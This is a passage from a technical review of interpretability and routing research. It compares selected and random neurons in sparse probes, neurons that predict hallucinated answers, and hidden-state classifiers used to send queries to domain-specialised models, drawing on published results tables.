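Selected neurons beat random ones by a wide margin when a probe uses only a handful of neurons, but the margin shrinks as the number grows. DFAMS uses a relatively large number, 2,000, and its selected neurons beat random ones by a few points. Neurons selected on trivia questions to detect a model's wrong answers also work on biomedical questions, but similar classifiers mostly fail when the task changes along with the subject.

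### Probes limited to a few neurons

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes, linear probes that use at most k neurons in a layer. If such a probe works with k = 1, a single neuron carries the information.

The hard part is choosing the neurons, because a layer of 16,384 neurons contains 134 million different pairs and vastly more larger sets. The usual shortcut is to score each neuron separately and keep the k best. The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's average activation on examples with the label and on examples without it:

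$$s_j = \left|\,\bar a_j^{\,+}-\bar a_j^{\,-}\right|$$

In the toy probe on law and mathematics questions, neuron 1 averages 1.9 on law and 0.3 on mathematics, so it scores 1.6. Neuron 2 scores 1.25, and neuron 3, which averages 0.6 on both, scores 0. Other methods rank neurons by their weights in a probe trained on many neurons, or search directly for the best subset. After selecting k neurons with any of these methods, Gurnee and colleagues trained a new probe on only those neurons.

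They tested more than 100 features of text in seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their measure was F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true positives it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. These are average scores for the best layer:

| Neurons used | Random | Chosen by mean difference | Chosen by probe weights |
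|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.882 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.906 |

One selected neuron does better than eight random ones. But the advantage of choosing neurons by mean difference rather than at random falls from 0.26 with one neuron to 0.135 with eight. The choice of selection method matters much less than whether neurons are selected at all. Scoring by mean difference takes 0.3 seconds and comes within about 0.01 of the direct search for the best subset, which takes 53 seconds.

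The gap between selected and random neurons may be larger than measured. To save computation, the researchers first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences. If the random neurons also came from this shortlist, they were better than neurons drawn from the whole layer.

### Neurons for French, Go and patents

The features closest to a router's domains describe a whole passage's language, programming language or source, such as patents, court opinions or medical abstracts. For these features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the passage, as DFAMS does over a prompt. They found single neurons, mostly in middle layers, that were active almost only in French, in Go code or in US patent documents. One neuron is active on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages, so it can't be responding to that word alone.

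These neurons' activity doesn't match the labels exactly. The French neuron is also active on French names in other languages, and many code neurons are inactive on the comments inside code. A neuron that picked out ice hockey players responds to Canada more generally, so a router that relied on it might send a question about Canadian tax law to a sports collection. Patents and court opinions differ in layout and stock phrases as well as in subject, and probing can't determine which of these the neurons for text sources respond to.

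Other features needed several neurons. To detect the phrase "social security", the researchers added up the activations of three early-layer neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from other combinations of the two words. A probe for false statements needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90 percent accuracy, and the researchers suspect that it detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

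Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons, but parts of speech took about the same number at every size. Other features used more neurons in larger models. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting.

Single neurons also had less effect in the larger models. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model but by only 0.2 percent in the largest, which has 43 times as many neurons. Presumably other neurons in the largest model carry much of the same information. All seven models are small by current standards and have ungated feed-forward blocks, so these results may not hold for current models.

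### Why random neurons do well

Redundancy is the likely reason. Suppose every neuron in a layer averages 0.3 on law questions and −0.3 on mathematics questions, and varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. One such neuron is nearly useless. But if a probe averages k of them, the trace of the label stays at 0.3 while the noise shrinks to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Calling every positive average "law" then gives an accuracy of

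$$\Phi\!\left(0.3\sqrt{k}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Now suppose that careful selection finds neurons with twice the trace, 0.6:

| Neurons averaged | Ordinary neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.8% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 88.5% |
| 25 | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Selection is worth 16 points with four neurons and almost nothing with a hundred.

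Random neurons can match selected ones even if only some neurons carry the trace. If one neuron in ten carries it, at strength 0.6, a random set of 40 contains about four useful neurons. A plain average of all 40 gets about 65 percent, because the other 36 add only noise. A trained probe can learn to give those 36 no weight and reach 88.5 percent, the same as four selected neurons.

Using more neurons doesn't always close the gap completely, because averaging can't remove a disturbance that every neuron shares. For example, a legal question full of numbers could push all the neurons towards "mathematics" at once. If the shared disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.2, ordinary neurons level off at 93.3 percent accuracy however many the probe uses, while neurons with twice the trace and the same disturbance level off at 99.9 percent. A shared disturbance like this may explain the gap that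 remained in DFAMS after training.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Antverg and Belinkov found that a good probe with a random ranking can beat a weaker probe with its own best ranking. They ranked the 768 coordinates of the hidden state in multilingual BERT, an older text encoder, and used the probes to predict grammatical properties such as tense and gender.

The first of their three rankings uses the weights of a linear probe. The second adds, at each step, the coordinate that most improves a Gaussian probe, which models each class as a bell-shaped distribution. The third uses the mean difference between classes, which needs no probe. They used each ranking forwards and backwards, added a random one, and tested both probes with all seven.

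The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate than the linear probe, partly because it memorised words. The researchers tested for this by giving each word a random label, so that a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. The Gaussian probe learned them better than the linear probe did. With few coordinates, the linear probe was more accurate when it used the Gaussian probe's ranking than when it used its own.

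The researchers then tested which coordinates the model uses. Setting coordinates to zero had little effect: in layer 2, about 400 of the 768 could go without changing the model's predictions. So they pushed the coordinates towards another class instead. To change a word from feminine to masculine, they shifted each selected coordinate by a multiple of the difference between the two class averages:

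$$h_j \;\leftarrow\; h_j + \alpha_j\left(\bar h_j^{\,\text{masc}}-\bar h_j^{\,\text{fem}}\right)$$

The multiplier $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the top coordinate and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. Shifting 50 coordinates in layer 2 this way changed 49 percent of predictions for Spanish words. In 37 percent of all cases, the model predicted the same word with a different gender. Setting the same 50 coordinates to zero changed 1 percent of predictions and never changed only the gender.

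By this test, the Gaussian ranking was usually the worst and the mean difference the best. For English tense in layer 2, the mean-difference ranking changed only the tense in 38 percent of cases with 30 coordinates, while the Gaussian ranking needed 150 to reach 26 percent. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the mean difference tends to find coordinates the model uses. But the test favours that ranking because the size of each coordinate's shift also depends on the difference in averages. For a given multiplier, the top coordinates by mean difference are therefore shifted the most, which may explain some of the advantage. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total shift.

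The mean-difference ranking was also the most consistent across languages. For singular and plural, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 coordinates, against 13 expected by chance.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used sparse probes to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, in current models. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions the model always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's contribution while the model was writing the answer, so a router that decides before the model writes anything couldn't use these values.

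Their measure, CETT, compares the length of the vector that a neuron adds to the hidden state with the length of the whole feed-forward block's output:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{|a_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{down}}\,a\rVert}$$

Here $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, the product of the gate and up sides, and $w_j$ is its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. For example, an activation of −4, a column of length 0.5 and a block output of length 10 give a CETT of 0.2. An activation of +4 would give the same value, because CETT ignores the sign.

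Gao and colleagues averaged CETT over the words that state the answer and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on all the neurons. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and drives most weights to exactly zero. They call the neurons with positive weights "hallucination neurons". These make up less than 0.04 percent of neurons in every model, and Llama 3.1 8B has about nine.

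The researchers compared these neurons with equally many random ones. All the classifiers trained on trivia questions, and 50 percent is guessing. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with random neurons, then with selected ones:

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7 / 78.4 | 59.4 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 91.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 / 76.9 | 56.0 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 71.9 |
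| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 / 70.1 | 52.9 / 66.0 | 50.6 / 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 / 82.7 | 66.9 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 96.7 |

Selected neurons beat random ones by at least 14 points on trivia in each of these models, as one would expect with so few neurons, and most of this advantage carries over to biomedicine. The exception is Llama on questions about invented things, where selected neurons do worse than both random ones and guessing.

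More than one selection of neurons can be useful. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with some changes on Gemma 3 4B, using trivia, biomedical and general web questions. The probes kept between 4 and 10 neurons per dataset. Of the 22 neurons selected in total, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps can depend on small changes in the data.

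The selections were therefore unstable. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the overlap between two selections (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) averaged 0.45 to 0.69. They also tried an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons instead of picking one. At most a quarter of the original neurons ranked equally high under it, and none did for the web questions. Antverg and Belinkov found much the same problem in an older model, where the ranking depended heavily on the probe that produced it.

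The web-question probe reached an AUC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, even though it shared no neurons with the biomedical probe. The two probes may have picked different neurons from the same correlated groups, which would explain the transfer. But when the web-question probe was used to label each biomedical answer right or wrong, it averaged only 54 percent over the two classes. Its ranking of the answers transferred much better than its cut-off between right and wrong, so a router would need to reset the cut-off for each new collection of questions.

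Evidence that these neurons cause wrong answers is weaker. Gao and colleagues found that amplifying them generally made models more compliant, for example more willing to accept false premises. Cavus and colleagues set them to zero and saw trivia accuracy fall from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. They say this effect is larger than that of zeroing random neurons from the same layers, but they report 48.2 percent for random neurons, which would be a drop more than half as large.

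### From trivia to law and code

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested transfer more broadly, with six datasets they call domains and five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,000 questions per domain and marked its answers right or wrong. Their simpler version of CETT, $a_j\lVert w_j\rVert$, keeps the sign and doesn't divide by the block's output. The length $\lVert w_j\rVert$ is constant for each neuron, so it rescales that neuron's values. This affects which neurons are selected unless they standardised the values first, because a neuron with larger values needs a smaller weight and so incurs a smaller L1 penalty.

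For each model, they trained one classifier per domain and tested each on all six. The rows below are the training domains, the columns are the test domains, and the values are AUCs averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (free text) | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law (five options) | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
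| Finance (three labels) | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science (four options) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals (two labels) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code (two labels) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The average score is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, where random guessing would give 0.5. The score drops for every model, by between 0.160 and 0.294, so the overall result looks reliable.

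The individual cells are much less reliable. Their test sets range from 264 questions to only 26 for Llama 3.1 8B on moral judgments. In a robustness check, that model's AUC within the moral domain had a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.544 to 0.935. Some results also changed a lot between analyses. The same model's AUC on finance was 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in the robustness check, with an upper confidence bound of 0.777.

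Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons, but their domains also differ in task. The finance task is to label the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task is to say whether a program has a security flaw. Transfer is best between law and science, the only two multiple-choice datasets. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to the structured reasoning that both subjects require, but the shared answer format is a simpler explanation. Earlier results are consistent with this, since the probes of Gao and colleagues and of Cavus and colleagues transferred from trivia to biomedicine, where the subject changes but the task is still to answer a factual question.

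Format might also explain why some classifiers do worse than guessing. Nemotron-Mini-4B's code classifier has an AUC of 0.210 on moral judgments. With 66 test questions, that is about four standard errors below 0.5 if right and wrong answers are equally common, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. But the result could also arise if the model answers "yes" too often about security flaws and too rarely about moral questions. Detecting "yes" would then be enough to predict errors on code and correct answers on morals. Comparing right and wrong answers among questions where the model gave the same reply would test this.

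The transfer test also reuses both the neurons selected on law and their weights, so it can't show which of them failed to transfer. One could keep the law neurons, retrain only their weights on science, and compare the result with a classifier trained the same way on equally many random neurons. If the law neurons did better, the selection would have transferred even though the original classifier didn't. Vaddi and Vaddi compared their neurons with random ones only when scaling activations, not when predicting errors. In the scaling test, zeroing the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

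### Sparse-autoencoder features against ordinary probes

If neurons are hard to select from because each one mixes several meanings, selection might work better with cleaner units, which sparse autoencoders are meant to provide. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested them on 113 binary classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. It trained probes on 16 or 128 autoencoder features, chosen by mean difference, and compared them with five standard methods, including logistic regression, that used the last token's hidden state.

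The researchers imitated a practitioner by using validation data to pick the best method for each task, first from the five standard methods and then with the autoencoder probes added. The autoencoder probes were picked for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average score on the test data. The researchers had expected them to help in harder conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent and flipped up to half of the labels. The autoencoder probes did not help on average in any of these conditions.

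Autoencoders look better in some comparisons because the baseline is weak. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's maximum over all tokens, the autoencoder probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6 percent of datasets, up from 2.2 percent. When the baseline also used all tokens, through a learned weighting, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that studies with positive and negative results often differ in features, classifiers and pooling, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

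Later studies mostly support the negative result. On artificial activations whose true features are known, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.974 for ordinary probes and about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports the same average score, 92.21, for both approaches on eight text-classification datasets, although the paper attaches a corrigendum to these results. A newer type of autoencoder in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older ones on a standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

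One advantage of autoencoder features over a plain list of neurons is that people can often tell what they respond to. One feature separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and human ones with a space. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. A router built on such features could fail in the same way, though its designers might notice sooner. Kantamneni and colleagues also traced the punctuation problem with an ordinary probe, by checking which words in a large text collection it scored highest.

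### When selection should help

The evidence that selected neurons beat random ones is clearest when a router can use only a few neurons. With one to eight neurons in the Pythia models, or a few dozen in the hallucination studies, random subsets contain too little information about the label to match the selected neurons.

Little training data should also favour selection, since a probe on four good neurons has only four weights to learn, compared with 2,000 for a probe on 2,000 random neurons. But selection needs labels too. With ten law questions, ten mathematics questions and the same noise as in the redundancy example, the difference between a useless neuron's mean activations on the two subjects has a standard deviation of 0.45. Among 10,000 useless neurons, the largest difference will be around 1.7. A good neuron, which averages 0.6 on law and −0.6 on mathematics, has a true difference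 of only 1.2, so useless neurons will take many of the top places. With 1,000 questions per subject, the largest useless difference falls to about 0.17 and the good neurons stand out.

This may be partly why autoencoder features didn't help Kantamneni and colleagues when data were scarce, since they had to use the same few examples to choose the features and train the probe. Selection is more likely to help when it uses a larger labelled set for a related task. DFAMS scores its neurons on separate queries, but nobody has tested whether that lets its router learn from fewer examples.

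Rare labels raise the same difficulty. A set of 1,000 questions with only ten on tenancy law contains little more information about tenancy law than those ten do, so selection should help mainly if the neurons were chosen using other data. Rare labels may also lack a neuron of their own. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that common and important features tend to have dedicated neurons, while rarer ones share neurons with other features. That would make a single neuron for French much more likely than one for tenancy law.

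## Hidden-state traces used to recognise a query's domain

A router that uses the whole hidden state doesn't need to select neurons. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) built one that labels each query as mathematics, biomedicine, law or humanities and sends it to the model assigned to that domain. This produced more correct answers than sending every query to the model assigned to its actual domain. Almost all of the gain was on mathematics questions, and it can only have come from those that the router sent to other models.

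### One number per layer

To look for patterns, the researchers took the hidden state of the last prompt token and reduced it to two numbers at each layer, the mean and the standard deviation of its coordinates:

$$\mu_l = \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_{l,j}, \qquad \sigma_l = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(h_{l,j}-\mu_l\right)^2}$$

Here $h_{l,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of the hidden state at layer $l$, and $d$ is the number of coordinates. A query's trace is the series of these values from the first layer to the last, so a 32-layer model gives 32 standard deviations. The means were less stable across models, so most results use only the standard deviation.

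A trace leaves out most of what the hidden state contains. The vectors (2, −2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −2) have a cosine similarity of 0, yet both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. When the mean is close to zero, $\sigma_l$ is approximately the vector's norm divided by $\sqrt d$, so the trace mainly records the norm of the hidden state at each layer.

That length tends to grow with depth whatever the text is about. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes the growth as a general property of such models, and *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues interpret the rising standard deviation as a growing sensitivity to the characteristics of each dataset, but a rise that occurs for every query isn't evidence of that. Gaps between the domains' traces could be evidence of it if they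 are large compared with the spread within each domain. The researchers plot these gaps but don't measure them.

Traces were plotted for Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are all small and old by current standards. The traces mostly clustered by domain, although mathematics and biomedicine overlapped, especially in Gemma. In Llama 2, the domains fell within similar ranges and only law clearly stood out. The text encoder DeBERTa showed no clear pattern. Fine-tuning Phi-3 and Llama 2 on particular subjects left their traces mostly unchanged.

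### Four domains from one benchmark

The domain labels come from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers drew 30 subjects at random, with 7,358 questions in total, and merged them into four domains following MMLU's published categories. Under these labels, formal logic belongs to the humanities and chemistry to biomedicine. The researchers added a specialised dataset for each domain: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MEDMCQA (medical exam questions), CaseHOLD (court rulings) and articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

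One proposed explanation for the overlap between mathematics and biomedicine is that both rely on structured, logical reasoning. Prompt length might explain it just as well. MMLU's law questions are mostly long descriptions of cases and its history questions often quote a passage, while many mathematics and biology questions are only a sentence or two long. The domains were not matched for length.

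The test used twelve datasets, four each for medicine, mathematics and law, and most had their own prompt template. The MMLU prompts list lettered options and end with "Answer:", those for the competition problems in MATH ask for the answer in a box, and the OrcaMath word problems have no instructions. In Phi-3, traces from the same domain differed in the early layers, particularly for law, but followed similar curves from about layer 16.

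This is some evidence for the researchers' claim that hidden states capture fundamental characteristics of a domain and not superficial features of the text. But they plot each domain separately, and since traces generally rise with depth, curves from different domains may also look alike. A template could also change the direction of a hidden state without changing its length much, which the trace would miss. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) reports that a classifier using the last hidden layer of Llama 2 7B could distinguish ten prompt formats with at least 98 percent accuracy on all 31 tasks. The last layer therefore still contains information about the template, and a router that reads the full hidden state could pick it up.

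### Routing between versions of Phi-3

The router's classifier takes the full hidden state as input. It is a three-layer network trained on Phi-3-mini's raw hidden states for 4,000 MMLU questions, with the four domains as labels. The router sends mathematics queries to a version of Phi-3-mini fine-tuned on mathematics, biomedical queries to a medical version, and law and humanities queries to the original model.

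The baseline sends every question to the model assigned to its true domain. The other routers use the same 4,000 questions. One is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and another is a "semantic router" that uses a small text encoder to compare the query with 1,000 example questions per domain. A third applies the three-layer network to DeBERTa's hidden states, and the fourth classifies the query with Phi-3 after a full pass that includes generation. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

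| Router | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | MEDMCQA | USMLE | CaseHOLD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned model (baseline) | 0.683 | 0.400 | 0.057 | 0.258 | 0.228 | 0.487 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 hidden states | 0.665 | 0.560 | 0.144 | 0.270 | 0.241 | 0.492 | 0.395 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.668 | 0.395 | 0.060 | 0.261 | 0.228 | 0.487 | 0.350 |
| Semantic router (small text encoder) | 0.658 | 0.374 | 0.064 | 0.248 | 0.255 | 0.480 | 0.336 |
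| DeBERTa hidden states | 0.630 | 0.183 | 0.086 | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.480 | 0.313 |
| Phi-3 with generation | 0.648 | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.257 | 0.232 | 0.480 | 0.302 |

The semantic router's average looks like a mistake, since its six scores average 0.347, not 0.336.

The hidden-state router's average score is 4.3 percentage points higher than the baseline's, a relative gain of 12.3 percent. Its net gain across the six datasets is 0.259, and 95 percent of that comes from GSM8K (0.160) and MATH (0.087). The router does slightly worse than the baseline on MMLU, the source of its training questions. Scores on MEDMCQA barely separate the routers, because all of them are within 0.02 of the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

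### Why perfect recognition would score 0.400

Every question in GSM8K is a mathematics question. A classifier that recognised this every time would send them all to the mathematics model and score 0.400, the same as the baseline. On MATH it would score 0.057. The hidden-state router can only have scored higher by labelling some mathematics questions as biomedicine, law or humanities.

The scores also give a minimum for how many. Let $g$ be the share of GSM8K questions that the router got right by leaving the mathematics model, and $l$ the share that it got wrong by doing so. Then

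$$g - l = 0.560 - 0.400 = 0.160$$

so $g$ is at least 0.16. If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the classifier mislabelled at least 16 percent of GSM8K. The same reasoning gives at least 8.7 percent for MATH.

Fine-tuned DeBERTa may well have recognised the domains better. In this experiment, a router that recognises the domain perfectly can't improve on the baseline, and DeBERTa's scores outside MMLU are all within 0.005 of the baseline. Near-perfect recognition would produce such scores, but other combinations of choices could too. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues report how many questions the chosen models answered correctly, but not how often each classifier identified the right domain.

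The mislabelling probably helped because the mathematics model was a poor choice for these questions. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned models may have overfitted to their training data. If the original Phi-3 answered 70 percent of GSM8K correctly (an invented figure), a router could score 0.560 by sending it a random 53 percent of the questions and the rest to the mathematics model. The evaluation lacks an obvious baseline in which the original model answers every question.

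Routing questions away from the mathematics model could also lower scores. The router that used DeBERTa's hidden states fell to 0.183 on GSM8K, and the one that used Phi-3 with generation fell to 0.118. They may have sent many questions to the medical model, or moved the questions that the mathematics model would have answered correctly. The hidden-state router may have been somewhat able to choose which questions to move, or it may have been lucky in where it sent them. Counting how many questions each model received and how many of those it answered correctly would help distinguish these explanations.

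The researchers also trained the classifier on fewer layers, always starting from the first. It began to beat the baseline only when it included layer 26, and did best with all 32. Dropping later layers lowered its score most on GSM8K. They take this to mean that the later layers maintain representations of the domain, but better recognition can't explain a score above the baseline on GSM8K. The last layers must have led the classifier to send questions to models other than the mathematics model more often, or to choose better which questions to send to them.

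### The right domain and the right model

Recognising a query's domain is enough for routing only if one model is best for the whole domain. Li and colleagues found that leading routers do badly when that condition isn't met. On the 410 questions that at most three of their 20 models answered correctly, two of these routers scored only 24.6 and 23.2 percent.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, looked more closely at why hidden states can help with the choice of model. Their simplest router finds the 100 training questions nearest to a query and picks the model that did best on them. They ran it on two collections of benchmarks, RouterBench and SPROUT, with either a text encoder or the last token's hidden state at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The score is the share of correct answers minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 sizes of penalty.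 In these results, the training data never included the dataset the query came from:

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest questions by text encoder | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| The same, restricted to the query's answer format | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| Nearest questions by hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

With the text encoder, most of a query's neighbours came from a single dataset, which was rarely the one that best predicted how the models would compare on that query. Using hidden states instead raised the share of neighbours with the query's answer format (multiple choice or free text) from 76.4 to 99.9 percent on RouterBench and from 58.9 to 90.2 percent on SPROUT.

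Format seems to explain much of the advantage on RouterBench. Restricting the text encoder to questions in the right format recovered 92 percent of the gain there, but only 27 percent on SPROUT. The restriction also changed which datasets the neighbours came from, so format may not be the only cause. Better cost estimates also produced much of the gain on RouterBench. With no cost penalty, none of the routers that Torti and colleagues tested on unfamiliar datasets beat the best single model.

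Format may also explain the odd result on GSM8K. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues trained their classifier only on multiple-choice questions, while GSM8K and MATH require free-text answers. If hidden states separate the two formats as sharply in Phi-3 as in Qwen2.5, these questions produced hidden states very different from those in the training data, and the classifier may have mislabelled them for that reason.

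Making the groups match topics more closely doesn't necessarily improve routing either. In *What the Router Sees Matters*, Pichlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2026) clustered 70,000 examples from seven datasets by their hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B. With ordinary averaging, the clusters mostly followed the source dataset and usually contained a single language. A trained pooling method produced clusters that mixed languages and matched topics better. They then fine-tuned a small add-on to the model for each cluster and sent each test question to the add-on for its cluster. Average accuracy was 0.65 to 0.66 with both pooling methods. But each add-on was trained on its own cluster, so topic might matter more when the models are fixed in advance.

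### Domain or dataset

A classifier that seems to recognise law may instead recognise the phrasing, length or format of the datasets the law questions came from. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, points out that datasets are imperfect proxies for the tasks researchers use them to study. Lee acknowledges the problem in his own routing experiment, where each task type came from only one source. His table of which model to use for each task type therefore equally shows which model to use for each dataset.

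Probes can tell datasets apart even when their subjects match. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B to identify which of seven collections a chatbot conversation came from. After they removed known markers, such as placeholders for names, and hid the chatbot's replies, the probe was right 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing.

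They then compared three of the collections in pairs, selecting conversations so that both collections in a pair had the same mix of topics, purposes and lengths. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 74.9 and 83.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a separate test, a classifier that used only the number of turns and words barely beat guessing. The probes were evidently detecting something subtler than topic or length. Exam questions differ from chat logs, but they probably also carry traces of who wrote them and how.

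Hipolito Garcia and colleagues tried several datasets and templates in each domain and still saw similar traces, which suggests that the traces reflect more than MMLU's peculiarities. But legal datasets can share a style as well as a subject, so similar traces across them might reflect legal prose rather than legal content. The researchers also concede that a trace may mix the subdomains in their queries, and that the clustering might not hold for other datasets with the same label. They present this variability as an advantage because it shows how the model responds to new data, but it would cause a router designed around fixed domains to make more mistakes.

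They could have tested the claim with the classifier they already had. It learned the domains from MMLU and then processed GSM8K, MEDMCQA and CaseHOLD, so its labels for those questions would show whether recognition carries over to new datasets. A fair test would also include the baseline that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends for probes in general, a simple classifier that uses only visible features of the prompt, such as its length and keywords. Only accuracy above that baseline would be evidence that the model's hidden states contain information those features don't provide.

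## Telling mathematics from code when the wording misleads

Changing a query's wording while keeping its task can show whether a classifier depends on the wording. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) used GPT-4o to make 500 mathematics problems look like coding tasks. With Qwen3-32B, a trained probe that averages activations over the prompt labelled 87 percent of the original problems as mathematics, but only 12 percent after the lightest rewrite. A cruder method using only the lengths of the model's internal vectors still labelled 92 percent correctly.

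Chen and colleagues conclude that methods without gradient training tend to be more robust than trained ones. The averaged probe clearly fails, but the length method's score is less impressive than it looks, because the method also misses most genuine coding prompts on the same model.

### Two methods without gradient training

Both untrained methods start from the vectors that the model's weight matrices produce during prefill. For one matrix, let $y_t$ be its output for token $t$, with $d$ coordinates, and let $T$ be the number of tokens. The first method, VecStat, records the mean and variance of each coordinate over the tokens:

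$$S = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-S)\odot(y_t-S)$$

The second, NormStat, reduces each vector to its scaled length, $\lVert y_t\rVert/\sqrt d$, and records the mean and variance of that length. For vectors with 4,096 coordinates, VecStat keeps 8,192 numbers per matrix and NormStat keeps two.

Chen and colleagues compute the same statistics for each category from labelled example prompts. "Training-free" therefore means only that there is no gradient descent, since the methods still need labels. To classify a new prompt, they treat its statistics and each category's as bell curves and measure how far apart the curves are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt with mean $m$ and variance $v$ and a category with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, it is

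$$D_k = \frac12\left[\log\frac{\sigma_k^2}{v}+\frac{v+(m-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}-1\right]$$

and the category with the smallest divergence wins. Suppose a prompt's mean length is 1.2, while mathematics averages 1.1 and code 1.5, all with a variance of 0.04. The divergence is 0.125 from mathematics and 1.125 from code, so the label is mathematics. VecStat adds up this quantity over all coordinates. (The published formula for that sum has the wrong variance in one denominator.) Both methods then average their scores over all the linear modules in the model.

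A second version of VecStat omits the variances and picks the category whose mean vector has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's. For two categories and one matrix, this is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two category means after each mean is scaled to length 1. It closely resembles the mean-difference score that Gurnee and colleagues used to select neurons.

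For NormStat, Chen and colleagues scale each matrix's input to length 1 before multiplying, apparently token by token, so the length of the output depends on how strongly the matrix responds to the input's direction. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues instead plotted traces that mostly recorded the length of the hidden state.

The trained classifiers use only the last layer. The "averaged probe" is a two-layer network that takes the mean over all tokens, and the "last-token probe" is the same network applied to the final token. A third, linear probe also takes the mean. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small text encoder. They trained all four on the same labelled prompts that the untrained methods use, and tested seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

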